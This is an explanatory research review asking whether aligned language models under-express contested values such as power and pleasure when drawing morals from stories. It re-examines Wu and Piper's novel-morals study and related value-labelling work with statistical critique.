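# Do aligned language models avoid expressing socially contested values even when a text supports them?

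## What are socially contested values, and what would avoiding them look like?

Socially contested values are goals, chiefly power, status and pleasure, that people rate low on average and disagree about. By contrast, almost everyone rates care for family and friends near the top. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to interpret stories and write fiction, and both tasks involve expressing some values and leaving others out. Developers train these models to be helpful and harmless, which might lead them to pass over contested values even where a text plainly supports them. Testing this requires a map of human values and a definition of avoidance strict enough that an experiment could show the models don't do it.

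### Ten values in a circle

Most psychologists who study values use the classification that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz treats a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Wanting to succeed at whatever one takes up is a value in this sense, but wanting to win a particular game is not. He distinguished ten values by the motive behind each. The table lists them in order of importance, using figures from Schwartz and Bardi (2001). *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* averaged ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations. The last column is the standard deviation of the national averages, so a larger number means more disagreement between nations.

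| Value | What the person is after | Broad group | Average rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence | 4.72 | 0.27 |
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and creating for oneself | Openness to change | 4.42 | 0.27 |
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | 4.42 | 0.18 |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation | 4.38 | 0.42 |
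| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation | 4.19 | 0.47 |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement | 3.85 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | On the border of openness and self-enhancement | 3.73 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | 2.85 | 0.55 |
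| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | 2.35 | 0.41 |

The theory arranges the values in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, and then power again. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) compare it to a colour wheel, on which each hue shades into the next. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a single night out can serve both hedonism and stimulation. Values on opposite sides conflict, and Schwartz (2022) lists power against universalism, and tradition against hedonism, among the conflicts that people feel nearly everywhere.

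The four broad groups are arcs of this circle. Self-transcendence, which puts other people's interests first, is opposite self-enhancement, which puts one's own first. Openness to change is opposite conservation. Hedonism does not clearly belong to one group. Schwartz and Cieciuch assigned it to openness in their statistical analysis because it correlated more strongly with openness in most of their samples. If a study of language models reports only the four groups, a high score for self-direction, which also counts toward openness, can mask a low score for hedonism.

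Status falls under the value of power, which Schwartz and Bardi measured with four items: social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. Power, which is about standing above others, overlaps with achievement, which is about showing competence. Winning a prize, for example, does both. One of Schwartz and Cieciuch's achievement items describes a person who wants others to recognise what she achieves, and in five of their samples the answers to it partly tracked the wish to dominate. They suggest that recognition brings admiration, which brings influence.

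Security is harder to class as uncontested than benevolence. Although it ranks fourth of the ten values, its importance varies as widely between nations as that of power. Teachers in Singapore ranked it first, while American students ranked it sixth. Schwartz and Bardi argue that security helps a group live in harmony but loses some support because it also restrains people's desires and protects the status quo.

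### What people rank low, and what they dispute

The respondents in that survey rated single items such as "wealth" or "loyal" as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7. Benevolence came first and power last in the 13 national samples, and also among some 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and some 19,000 students in 54. On average, a nation's ratings correlated at 0.92 with the average of the other nations. The clearest exceptions were the black African samples, where the average person put conformity first, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi attribute the African result to large, crowded households, in which daily life depends on everyone obeying shared norms.

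They also offer a theory of why power comes last. Pursuing power often means exploiting or harming others, so the people who bring up children discourage it, although every society has to tolerate some striving for power to motivate effort and justify its hierarchies. Pleasure poses little threat to others, but it mainly benefits the person who enjoys it, so parents and teachers have little reason to instil it as a value.

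People can rate a value low without rejecting it. Even power averages 2.35, well above the zero that means "not important". Most people give it some weight in their lives, and finding a lesson about power or enjoyment in a story is not a misreading or a sign of bad character.

How much groups disagree about a value is harder to establish than how highly they rank it. Schwartz and Bardi report low consensus on hedonism, which had the widest spread of all ten values among both teachers and students. American students ranked it third and Singapore's teachers eighth, though part of that gap is due to age, since teachers generally rate hedonism lower than students do. They report "very high consensus" on power, which nations agree belongs at the bottom, though nations differ in how low they rate it. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected newer data from 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020, with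 values divided more finely into 19. The middle half of the group averages for power over resources spans 0.59 points, nearly twice the span for achievement (0.32) and nearly four times that for personal security (0.15). Only tradition, at 0.61, varies more. These spans are rough, because the questionnaire does not support strict comparison of group averages and most of the samples were convenience samples.

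*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), a study of story morals, calls the rarer values "socially contested" and states that cultures differ in how far they endorse less popular values such as power. The newer figures support this for power and tradition, but not for every unpopular value. Stimulation also ranks in the lower half, and its spread is unremarkable. Hedonism ranks ninth of the 19, so "disputed" describes it better than "unpopular".

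Most disagreement about values is between people in the same country. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement between countries. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite Fischer and Schwartz for the estimate that a person's country explains only 2 to 12 per cent of the differences between individuals. Across 70 countries, Schwartz and Rubel, in *Sex differences in value priorities*, found that men rate power and hedonism higher than women do, but the differences are small. The largest, for power, is about a third of a standard deviation. A comparison between a model and "human readers" therefore depends on which readers are chosen, and even a panel from a single country can disagree a good deal.

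A contested value is one that people rank low on average and disagree about. The main examples are power, which includes status, and hedonism. Tradition fits this definition at least as well as hedonism does, so it is a useful control. A model that avoids contested values in general should also express tradition less than the text supports. If it does this only with power and hedonism, it is probably not avoiding them because they are contested. A likelier reason is that both values serve the self.

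### From base model to chat model

Every chatbot begins as a base model. Its developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. A base model continues whatever text it receives in the same style, whether that text is a sermon or a gangster's boast. It doesn't reliably answer questions or respond kindly.

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an aligned chat model in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate good answers to example requests. In preference optimisation, people, or another model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the developers train on many thousands of these choices. One way is to build a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer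 A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 73 per cent if A leads by one point. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then shifts the chat model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

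"Helpful" and "harmless" are the aims behind these examples and choices. A helpful answer does what the user asked for, correctly and fully. A harmless one does not help anyone do damage, and does not abuse or endanger the reader. Neither aim forbids a moral about ambition or enjoyment, and helpfulness seems to call for one if the text supports it. But raters choose between whole answers, so if they slightly prefer a warm lesson to a cynical one, the chat model can become warmer about every story without anyone intending it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue that a related difficulty arises because preference learning needs specific target values to optimise for, which makes the method awkward to adapt to users whose values differ.

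### When a gap counts as avoidance

For a given text and value, let *h* be the share of human readers who express the value when free to interpret the text as they like. Let *m* be the share of a model's interpretations that express the value when the model is asked to interpret the same text many times. The model under-represents the value if the average of *m* over all texts is lower than the average of *h*. It avoids the value if *m* is lower than *h* on the texts where *h* is high.

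The two can come apart completely. Imagine ten stories. In nine of them 5 per cent of readers draw a lesson in favour of pleasure, and in the tenth, a story about a feast, 60 per cent do. The human average is 10.5 per cent. Now imagine two models:

- Model A never draws the pleasure lesson from the nine stories but does so in 60 per cent of its outputs on the feast. Its average is 6 per cent.
- Model B matches the readers on the nine stories, at 5 per cent, and reaches only 15 per cent on the feast. Its average is also 6 per cent.

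Both models under-represent pleasure by the same amount, but only Model B avoids it. Model A has dropped the stray readings and kept the one that the text supports. Averages alone cannot distinguish the two models. They could even hide avoidance altogether if a model expressed pleasure often enough across the nine unsuitable stories to offset leaving it out of the feast story.

A few readers per story are not enough to measure *h* well. If a researcher has three readers per story and picks the stories where two of them mentioned power, some of those stories will have been selected by chance. A second panel of readers would mention power less often in response to them, and so would a model with no aversion to power. The researcher can avoid this problem by using one group of readers to choose the stories and another to compare with the model. The researcher should also decide in advance how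 many readers count as "many".

### Three morals from one fable

In Aesop's fable of the Ant and the Grasshopper, the ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper sings. When winter comes, the grasshopper begs for food and the ant refuses. Wu and Piper use the fable to show how readers can draw different morals from the same story. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share. The first moral expresses achievement and, to some extent, security. The second expresses benevolence or universalism, depending on whether the grasshopper counts as a neighbour or as anyone in need. A reader could also conclude that a life spent entirely on storing food leaves out the pleasure of singing, a moral that expresses hedonism.

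Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose hard work as the fable's moral, 30 choose sharing and 10 choose pleasure, while a model's 100 outputs split 75, 25 and 0. The missing ten points lower the model's average for hedonism, but they are weak evidence of avoidance because few readers drew that lesson from the fable. A better test is a retelling that dwells on the music and has the ant die of exhaustion beside a full granary. If 50 of 100 readers now choose pleasure but only 5 of 100 model outputs give that moral, the model is avoiding the value. If about 50 outputs give it, the model was following the text in the first test too.

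The same fable can illustrate the difference between recognizing a value, professing it and expressing it. A model recognizes hedonism if it reads the sentence about singing and correctly picks that label from Schwartz's ten values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability separately from the model's own preferences and from whether the situation is morally acceptable. If the model is asked how important pleasure is to it, its answer concerns the values it professes. It expresses a value when it is given only the story, asked for the moral, and answers with that value. A model could label hedonism perfectly and never volunteer it as the moral, yet it might do so at once when told to answer as someone who lives for enjoyment. Han and colleagues distinguish the values a model expresses by default from those it expresses because the prompt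 demands them, and a claim that models avoid a value is about what they express by default.

A text can also mention a value without endorsing it. "Those who sing all summer go hungry in winter" is a moral against pleasure. A word count or a hasty labeller would put it under hedonism, although it recommends self-discipline, which Schwartz classes under conformity. Fiction raises the same problem on a larger scale, since a story about a tyrant can depict power throughout without endorsing it. Researchers who want to know whether a model expresses a contested value have to count only the outputs that treat the value as worth pursuing. They have to apply the same rule to human readers' responses, because many people also condemn the grasshopper in this fable.

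## Which values do models leave out of the morals they draw from stories?

Wu and Piper found that power and pleasure appear less often in the morals two chat models draw from novels than in the morals people draw from the same novels. This is the most direct evidence so far that models pass over contested values when they interpret a text. The evidence is weak, however, because few morals from either source express power, and because the models' prompt asked for widely accepted values while the instructions shown to the human writers did not.

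### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

The texts were Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, including *The Woman in the Dunes* from Japan, *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly* from Korea and *Time for the Stars* from the United States. Each summary is 300 to 500 words long in English. Wu and Piper produced a version of each summary in all 14 languages, making 196 passages. They used conventional translation services because a chatbot's translation might have biased human readers towards a chatbot's interpretation.

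Three people read each passage and each wrote a one-sentence moral, for a total of 588. Wu and Piper recruited them online, required them to be fluent in the language and live in a matching region, and checked that they had understood the passage. GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), which both predate the current generation of models, also wrote one moral each per passage, for another 392. Wu and Piper used five smaller models in other comparisons, but not in the one about values.

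To find the values in these 980 morals, Wu and Piper used a labelling method from *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In a single request, a language model receives a text with definitions of Schwartz's ten values and marks each value as present or absent, so a moral can receive several labels or none. Chen and colleagues also labelled Reddit comments with five moral concerns instead of Schwartz's values, and there a single request scored higher than separate requests on every concern. The scores recovered when each separate request included the model's answers on the other four concerns, so the model apparently uses each label as evidence about the others.

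GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled all the morals, including their own. The table gives the percentage of morals that received each label.

| Value | People, labelled by GPT-4o | GPT-4o, by GPT-4o | Gemini, by GPT-4o | People, labelled by Gemini | GPT-4o, by Gemini | Gemini, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
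| Benevolence | 12.9 | 33.2 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Universalism | 13.9 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 39.8 | 36.2 |
| Conformity | 6.8 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Stimulation | 5.3 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Power | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

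Power and hedonism are the only values that fall in all four comparisons (two models, each with two labellers). Wu and Piper also list achievement among the values that models under-represent, but in their figures it falls in one comparison and rises in the other three. Stimulation, which people also rate fairly low as a principle in their own lives, doesn't fall consistently either.

The two sets of labels differ on tradition, a value that is contested but not self-serving. According to Gemini's labels, tradition drops from 11.1 per cent of human morals to 3.1 per cent of GPT-4o's, the steepest fall on that side of the table. According to GPT-4o's labels, tradition is about as common in GPT-4o's morals as in human ones, and more common in Gemini's. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models neglect contested values in general or only self-serving ones.

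### How solid the gaps are

The percentages for power and hedonism are based on small numbers of morals. The next table converts them back into counts and adds Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The *p* value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people and the model really expressed the value equally often. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

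| Value | Labeller | People (of 588) | GPT-4o (of 196) | *p* | Gemini (of 196) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | GPT-4o | 16 | 3 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Power | Gemini | 43 | 4 | 0.005 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Hedonism | GPT-4o | 18 | 2 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Hedonism | Gemini | 54 | 13 | 0.30 | 11 | 0.14 |

Only power passes, and only with Gemini as the labeller. With GPT-4o as the labeller, the sample is too small to show much. If 2.7 per cent of human morals express power, then 196 model morals should contain about five that do, and a model would have had to produce none to reach a p-value of 0.05. When the two models are combined, the p-value for power is about 0.001 with Gemini's labels but 0.18 with GPT-4o's. For hedonism, GPT-4o's labels give the stronger result, with a p-value of 0.01 compared with 0.09 for Gemini's.

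Even the better results are weaker evidence than they appear, for two reasons. Testing ten values makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.005, and the best single result for power narrowly misses it. Fisher's test also assumes that the morals are independent. They are not, because each model read 14 novels, not 196, and tended to draw much the same lesson from a novel in every language.

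Wu and Piper measured this repetition with sentence embeddings, which represent each moral as numbers so that a program can score how similar two meanings are, with 1 meaning identical. Morals that people wrote for the same novel in different languages averaged about 0.42, compared with 0.57 for Gemini and 0.68 for GPT-4o. For a Dutch detective novel, the word "justice" appears in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages and in Gemini's in seven. It appears once in a sample of 14 human morals, where others concern the mistakes of experienced people, the evil in everyone and the value of not knowing. If GPT-4o repeats a moral about justice across languages, it can leave out a lesson about power up to 14 times for one novel. The test counts these as 14 pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one.

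The study gives much stronger evidence for an excess of popular values than for a shortage of contested ones. Self-direction and benevolence are more frequent in both models' morals with either labeller, and all eight differences pass the usual significance threshold. Universalism is also clearly more frequent in GPT-4o's morals, but the increase is less reliable in Gemini's.

Part of that excess comes from how the models write. By GPT-4o's labels, human morals express 0.83 values on average, Gemini's 1.21, and GPT-4o's own 1.74. At least 100 of the human morals received no label. Many were probably like "Fate always finds you", which is a fair lesson from a novel but fits none of Schwartz's ten values. *Story Morals* (Hobson, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project from the same university, reported a similar habit in GPT-4, which tended to put more than one theme into a moral, such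 as kindness and courage, while people's morals were mostly commands or maxims.

A model that expresses more values per sentence has more chances to mention power, which makes the shortage of power more striking. Power's share of all labels falls by between two-thirds and three-quarters, whichever labeller is used. This measure exaggerates the shortage, because adding safety to a moral about kindness lowers power's share of labels without making morals about power any less common. The share of morals that express a value is a better measure.

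### When a warning against power counts as power

The labels record whether a moral involves a value, not whether it endorses that value. Chen and colleagues chose this because they wanted a tool for measuring relevance and preferred to leave judgements to people. But it limits what the labels can show about whether models express contested values, since a moral that warns against a value can be labelled the same way as one that supports it. Both labellers filed under power a moral that warns that the quest for power can destroy a civilisation and calls for unity and peace. Gemini filed a warning not to trust temptations that cloud the senses under hedonism. One of Gemini's own Italian morals, that true wealth lies in understanding oneself and others and not in possessions or power, could also count as a moral about power.

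This could distort the gap in either direction. If most of the 43 human morals about power warn that it corrupts, then the models warn against power less often than people do, which would hardly suggest that training has taught them to disapprove of it. If instead half the human morals favour ambition or rank, while all ten of the models' power morals condemn them, then the models never recommended power, and the published percentages understate the difference. To find out, someone would have to sort the 53 morals by whether they favour or condemn power, which would take perhaps an afternoon.

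Both research groups had ways to separate the two cases. One of Chen and colleagues' test datasets labels each text as supporting a value, opposing it or unrelated to it. Hobson and colleagues asked GPT-4 and a group of students for each story's moral in three forms: as a sentence, as a phrase completed by "is good behavior", and as a phrase completed by "is bad behavior". When they ran these prompts on 1,760 folktales from 54 cultural groups, GPT-4 listed perseverance, forgiveness and respect for nature as good behaviour, and pride, stealing and overconfidence as bad behaviour. One of the largest groups of full-sentence morals linked greed with downfall. So GPT-4 does mention self-interest, at least to condemn it. But folktales also condemn greed, and nobody wrote human morals for this larger collection, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-4 moralised more than a person would have.

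Labels for rare values are also unreliable. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed on 85.3 per cent of all labels, but in most of those cases both marked a value as absent. Gemini found power in 43 human morals and GPT-4o in 16, so they must have disagreed about at least 27 of Gemini's 43. Chen and colleagues report modest accuracy for Schwartz values in their own tests and advise trusting totals over individual labels. Even totals can depend on the labeller. GPT-4o found security in 45 per cent of its own morals and 24 per cent of Gemini's, while Gemini found it in 73 per cent of GPT-4o's and 70 per cent of its own. An appendix to Wu and Piper's study names o4-mini, not GPT-4o, as the OpenAI model that did the labelling, so it is unclear which was used.

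### The models' instructions asked for accepted values

A larger problem is how Wu and Piper asked for the morals. They told each model to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in a given country and to write a moral that met three conditions, one of which was that it should "reflect values that are important and widely accepted in your culture". On the survey page, human writers were told to read a guide on writing morals, read the passage carefully and write its moral, with no mention of accepted values.

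A model that followed this instruction exactly would leave out power and pleasure even if it had no bias against them. It would also favour benevolence, as GPT-4o and Gemini did. The gap could therefore reflect how well the two models follow instructions rather than which values they express by default.

The instruction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It also required the moral to stay relevant to the story's events, which left a model some room to write about ambition if it read a novel that way. GPT-4 also favoured virtues in the folktale study, where the prompt simply asked for the story's moral. How much of the gap would remain under a neutral prompt is unknown, but it would be easy to test by rerunning the 196 passages without the instruction or by giving the instruction to a new group of human writers.

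A smaller worry is that Wu and Piper's cleaning of the human data made the human answers differ more from the models'. To keep out people who had used a chatbot, they looked for human morals that closely resembled the models' answers, inspected them by hand and replaced about 12 per cent of the total, or about 70 of 588. This was sensible, but some people will have reached a conventional moral on their own. The effect on how often the human morals mention power is probably small. If none of the discarded morals mentioned power and their replacements did so at the average rate that Gemini found, the swap added about five of the 43 that mention it. Without those five, the human figure would be 6.5 per cent, still more than twice that of either model.

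The use of summaries affects people and models alike, so it shouldn't bias the comparison, but it does limit what the comparison covers. A summary of a few hundred words keeps a novel's deaths and betrayals but loses most of its meals, jokes and love scenes, where a reader might find a case for pleasure. Translation seems to have been less of a problem, since two people's morals for the same novel were about equally similar whether they had read it in the original language or in translation.

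### Readers liked the models' morals better

Wu and Piper also asked a new group of readers which morals they preferred. For five of the novels, in all 14 languages, participants read the summary and chose which of two morals better captured a central lesson. Each type of pairing drew at least 210 choices. People strongly preferred morals written for the story they had just read about to morals written for another story, and slightly preferred those by writers from their own region. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every type of pairing, even when the human moral was written for the same story by someone from their own region.

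Hobson and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-4. They gave crowd workers 144 texts, including folktales, film summaries, Reddit posts and news articles, each with one moral by GPT-4 and two by students. Three workers judged the morals for each text. A majority picked GPT-4's moral as the most applicable for 68 per cent of the texts and as the least applicable for 11 per cent. Random picking would select it about a third of the time. The workers seemed to like morals that spelled out causes and effects.

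These results count against the idea that the models misread the stories. If readers accept a moral about justice more readily than another person's moral, it is a good moral for that story. But asking readers to choose between two morals can't show whether a model leaves out a value. For example, if 40 per cent of a novel's readers draw a lesson about loyalty and the other 60 per cent split evenly among six other lessons, one of them about power, the loyalty moral might still beat each of the others in head-to-head votes. A model that always wrote the loyalty moral would then win every comparison without ever expressing the lessons that most readers drew.

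If the raters in preference training also prefer broadly acceptable morals, training could reinforce those morals even if no one objects to power or pleasure as values. Percentages from two finished chat models can't show whether this happens or whether models have a specific penalty on contested values.

*Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) also relies on plausibility ratings. It presents a system that predicts how readers will respond to stories on Reddit. GPT-4o wrote the first predictions, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. One of the ten kinds of response is the moral, which a second model sorts into five broad groups of Schwartz values, one of which contains only hedonism. American adults rated at least 94 per cent of the predicted responses as plausible. The study did not collect morals written by readers, so it can't be used to find out which morals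 the predictions omit. If GPT-4o does tend to leave power out of its morals, a model trained on its answers probably will too, and anyone using that model to study thousands of stories would conclude that Reddit users rarely draw lessons about power.

### Newer models agree with each other even more

Nobody seems to have repeated the value comparison on newer models. The nearest evidence concerns a different task, judging which sentences in a text matter. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 120 web documents on which people had highlighted passages for their own purposes. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, to rank each document's sentences by importance, and kept each model's top fifth. On a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each chose 14 shared about four. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared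 nearly nine, though rival companies made them.

Some of that overlap is trivial, because people and models both favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore subtracted the overlap that position and length alone would produce. The remaining overlap, as a fraction of the sentences chosen, was 0.040 for two readers, 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two models from 2026. Newer models also agreed more with human readers, but this agreement stopped rising at about the level that readers reach with one another, while agreement among the models continued to rise.

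This makes it unlikely that newer models have become more varied in their interpretations, and uniform readings would tend to miss values that few readers pick out. The evidence is indirect, because the models chose sentences rather than writing morals, and nobody labelled the values in the sentences they passed over. The human data does have one advantage over the human data in the story-moral studies. People who highlight for themselves aren't following instructions, and shared instructions tend to make people's answers more alike. Wu and Piper's human writers did share instructions, so human readings may vary more than Wu and Piper measured.

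Models' writing shows a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than human stories did, and that changing the prompt or raising the randomness of the output did little to make them more varied. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) reversed the task of finding a moral by having models write nearly 13,000 stories from proverbs in several languages. Because the proverb fixes the lesson, these stories can't show which values a model would have chosen for itself.

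### The comparison nobody has made

Wu and Piper's value figures are all averages over 14 novels, so they can show that models under-represent a value but not that they avoid it. The same totals could come from very different distributions across the novels. For example, if the 43 human morals that Gemini labelled as expressing power are spread evenly, each novel has about three among its 42 human morals, or 7 per cent. No novel would then strongly support a lesson about power, and a model that always gave the leading interpretation would rightly almost never mention it.

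If all 43 of the readers' morals about power came from two novels, 51 per cent of those novels' readers would have drawn a lesson about power. GPT-4o wrote 28 morals for any two novels but only four about power in total, so at most 14 per cent of its morals for these two could be about power. Because the texts would plainly support the value, that difference would be good evidence of avoidance.

Wu and Piper have released their data, so anyone could test which of these is closer to the truth. They could use the human morals from seven of the languages to find the novels in which power is common, then compare the models' morals with the human morals from the other seven. Perhaps one or two of the 14 novels would qualify, since nobody chose them for their treatment of power or pleasure. A set of stories about ambition, rank and enjoyment, with at least 50 readers for each and labels that separate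 praise from blame, would give a much clearer answer.

The study also did not test a base model. If a base model mentioned power as rarely as the chat models do when drawing morals from these novels, the shortage would come from the books and web pages it learned from. If it mentioned power as often as people do, the shortage would come from the later training that turns a base model into a chat model.

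## Can models recognise power, status and pleasure when asked to label a text?

Chat models can usually recognise power and pleasure in a short text that expresses them plainly. If a model could not tell when a novel was about power, it would leave power out of the moral it drew, even if it was not avoiding the subject. Labelling studies give little evidence that models fail in this way. When models mislabel power, they more often seem to find too much of it than too little. The evidence on status is weaker, and none of these studies used novels or plot summaries.

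### Precision and recall

Researchers score a model's labels by comparing them with reference labels, which usually come from people. Recall is the share of texts expressing a value in which the model identifies that value. Precision is the share of the model's labels for a value that are correct.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 sentences express power, and a model labels 50 sentences as power, 30 of them correctly. Its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent, and its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. A model that missed most expressions of power would have low recall, and one that applied the label too widely would have low precision. Many studies combine the two into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.67.

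F1 tends to be lower for rare values even if the model is no worse at recognising them. Suppose only 4 of the 1,000 sentences express power, and the model again finds three-quarters of them and mislabels 20 others. Recall is still 75 per cent, but precision drops to 13 per cent (3 out of 23) and F1 to 0.22. Hedonism is rare in most collections of text, so a low F1 for it is weak evidence that models recognise it poorly, unless equally rare values score higher.

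### A thousand Russian texts

Chetvergov and colleagues published the most direct test in July 2026. They used 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. More than four-fifths of the texts came from collections of messages on sensitive topics or messages rated inappropriate. The models received the names of the ten values, without definitions or examples, and had to rank the three that best fitted each text.

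Chetvergov and colleagues tested 21 chat models and left one out of the main analysis because it gave a usable answer for only 58 per cent of the texts. Each of the other 20 gave one for at least 94.8 per cent, so they seldom refused to label the texts. Their first choice matched the reference label for 68.3 per cent of the texts, and their top three choices included it for 89.2 per cent. Random guessing would score 10 and 30 per cent respectively. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9 per cent right with its first choice.

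Recall ranged from 0.475 for universalism to 0.818 for benevolence, so recall for power and hedonism lies between those figures. Each value has the same number of texts, so overall accuracy equals average recall. Excluding benevolence, universalism and tradition (0.605), the other seven values, including power and hedonism, therefore average about 0.70.

Power and achievement together made up 19.81 per cent of the models' labels and 19.95 per cent of the reference labels. The totals could be this close even if the models overused one label and underused the other. If they did, they probably overused power, since they often labelled security texts as power and achievement texts as self-direction.

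Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers to find out which errors were more common than chance. Models labelled security texts as power 4.28 times as often as the shuffling predicted. A general habit of overusing "power" could not produce this result, because the shuffling kept the number of errors on each value and the number of times the model wrongly used each label. On nine security texts, at least half of the models labelled the text as power, typically by treating protective control as dominance. The same error could affect the labels on story morals. Models' morals express security more often than people's do, so a labeller that mistakes security for power might overcount power in the models' morals.

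Models mostly confused hedonism with stimulation, its neighbour on the circle. Overall, they labelled 14.5 per cent of hedonism texts as stimulation and 18.2 per cent of stimulation texts as hedonism, but individual models varied widely. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66 per cent of the stimulation texts as hedonism. If SOLAR's morals lacked pleasure, poor recognition would be a plausible reason. Applying that explanation to another model's morals would require testing that model's recognition too.

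Models often mistook calls for fair treatment of everyone for stories about kindness between individuals. They labelled 29.5 per cent of universalism texts as benevolence, and one Qwen model did this with 80 per cent of them. Models made the reverse error on only 2.9 per cent of benevolence texts. The high recall for benevolence is partly due to overuse of the label. It made up about 12 per cent of all labels, although only a tenth of the texts expressed benevolence, and about a third of the benevolence labels were wrong.

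This tilt resembles the excess of benevolence in models' story morals, but it takes labels from universalism rather than from power or pleasure. Models also used the tradition label too rarely, for 6.7 per cent of the total, often because they treated an inherited custom as mere obedience and labelled it conformity. Poor recognition would therefore explain a shortage of tradition in story morals better than a shortage of power.

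### Two models chose the texts

The accuracy figures may overstate the models' ability because other models selected the texts. Chetvergov and colleagues began with 70,649 candidates, which they labelled using ValueLlama, a model built for labelling values. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them again, with the option of answering "none", and the two models agreed on 14,516. For each value, Chetvergov and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring texts, limiting how many could come from one source. If both models overlook veiled forms of power, such as a compliment that puts someone in their place, such texts never entered the test.

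GPT-4.1-mini agreed with 57.6 per cent of ValueLlama's power labels, the highest rate for any value, which is some evidence that it can recognise power. It agreed with 32.4 per cent of the hedonism labels and found no value at all in 23.7 per cent of those texts. A blind spot is therefore more plausible for hedonism, although agreement was even lower for stimulation and self-direction, at about 20 per cent each. These rates cover only texts that ValueLlama labelled, so they leave out any power texts that ValueLlama missed.

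Twelve people then checked the chosen texts, with two people judging each text. Unlike the models, they had a guide with definitions and examples. Each person picked one main value per text. At least one of the two picked the reference label for 95.0 per cent of the texts, and both did for 61.1 per cent. Overall, 78.1 per cent of individual judgements matched the reference label. The two people judging a text picked the same value 62.4 per cent of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

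By these figures, two people disagreed with each other slightly more often than the average model disagreed with the reference label. The comparison favours the models because models also produced the reference labels. The models' accuracy rose only to 70.6 per cent on the 611 texts whose reference labels both people confirmed, so doubtful labels do not explain most of the models' errors.

The human check is good evidence that the texts labelled as power are about power, but it cannot identify the power texts that the selection discarded. To find those, people would have to label a random sample of the 70,649 candidates.

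Chetvergov and colleagues asked which value a short text expresses most clearly. A model that can answer this could still fail to notice that power is one of several themes a novel's plot supports, which it must do to draw a moral about power from the novel. An easy check would be to show the model a plot summary and a moral about power that a human reader wrote for it, then ask whether the moral fits.

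### Rare values in news and manifestos

In the ValueEval competitions, research teams try to detect Schwartz's values in arguments and political texts. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses ValueEval's English news articles and political manifestos. Reference labels mark each sentence with any of 19 finer values it expresses, and about half of the sentences express none. The 19 values split power into dominance over people and control of resources. They also include face, the wish to protect one's public image, which is the closest of the 19 to status.

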